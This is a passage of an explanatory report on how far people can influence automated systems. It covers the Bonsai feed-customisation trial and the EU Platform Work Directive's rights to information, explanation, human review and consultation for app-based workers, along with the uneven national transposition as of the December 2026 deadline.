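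Some newer systems give people much more to decide. *Bonsai* (2025), by Omar El Malki and colleagues, describes a tool that lets people say in ordinary language what they want in their feed, then see and change how the tool selects posts. In a trial lasting several weeks, 15 users of the social network Bluesky found new material and filtered out posts they didn't want, but they found that this took more effort than they were used to. The trial was too small to show how many people would keep making that effort, and those who wouldn't might be left with whatever the platform chose.

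### The right to an answer

Software may assign jobs, set pay and close accounts for people who work through apps such as Uber or Deliveroo. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) cites a finding by the EU agency Eurofound that over 40 per cent of platform workers describe intrusive surveillance, limited autonomy and game-like features in their work.

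The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires member states to give these workers several rights:

- *Information.* By a worker's first day, and before any change that affects working conditions, the platform must tell her what its software decides, which factors matter most, and how her own behaviour affects the result.
- *Explanation.* She can ask a trained contact person why the software took or supported a decision. If the platform closes her account or refuses to pay her, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect.
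- *Human review.* Only a human being may decide to suspend or close an account. If she asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. It must correct a decision that infringed her rights, or compensate her if it can't.
- *Consultation.* The platform must consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to introduce automated management or change it substantially. They can bring an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country has to pay for one.

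Suppose a courier, Lena, learns that refusing evening orders lowers her chance of getting work at lunchtime. She can now decide whether her free evenings are worth it. Privacy International (2026) wants workers to get this kind of explanation, which shows them what they could change to get the outcomes they prefer. The explanation gives Lena more influence over her own hours, but none over the rule that penalises her for refusing evening work.

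If a platform worker asks for a review, someone has a duty to answer her, which gives her recognition. She has influence only if the answer can change, and the platform may give good reasons for keeping it the same. Consultation with workers' representatives could affect the rule itself, but under existing EU law it means an exchange of views, and the platform doesn't need their consent. On Arnstein's ladder, this is consultation and not partnership, although workers can go to court if the platform skips it.

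If a platform's employees have no representatives, the platform only has to inform them of the changes. Self-employed workers have a right to explanations and review, but the directive doesn't give their representatives the same right to be consulted. Whether the platform has to consult anyone on Lena's behalf can therefore depend on her employment status. If the facts show that the platform directs and controls her work, the directive presumes that she is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) cites a European Commission estimate that platforms wrongly classify about one in five of their workers as self-employed.

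Some less prominent provisions may do more for workers' influence. Platforms must give workers a private way to contact one another and must not monitor it. They also must not punish workers for using their rights or use personal data to predict whether someone will join a union. Lena could use the private channel to find out whether other couriers object to the evening rule, which would make it harder for the platform to satisfy her with a polite reply.

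### The deadline

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to an EUobserver count cited in 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met some of the requirements. In late November, Human Rights Watch found eight countries that hadn't published a draft.

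Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers. Malta's employment department, DIER, says platform workers there can get a written explanation of automated decisions and have them reviewed, usually within a week.

Elsewhere, governments were at very different stages:

- Germany's labour ministry was still agreeing a draft with other departments, according to Head Topics' *Deutschland verpasst Frist*.
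- Poland published a draft in August and received over 700 comments. Interia's *Minął unijny termin. Polsce grożą dotkliwe kary*, an opinion piece, says that the ministry couldn't name a date for sending it to the cabinet.
- Latvia's welfare ministry sent its bill to other ministries only on 14 October, as Jauns.lv's *Два года оказалось мало* reports, and blamed objections from interested parties for the delay.

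On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*. The Commission can take governments that don't to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them.

When a law is passed doesn't determine how strong or complete it is. *A window of opportunity at risk* argues that the debate about adopting the directive in Germany has narrowed to how the law classifies workers. That question understandably dominates, because it affects sick pay and holidays as well as consultation. But a courier could win employee status and still have little influence over the software that manages her.

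It is too early to know how much influence the directive will give workers. To find out, researchers would need to record what workers' representatives asked for, what the platforms then changed, and how often a review reversed a decision. A survey asking couriers whether they feel heard wouldn't be enough, because people can be satisfied even with a button that does nothing.
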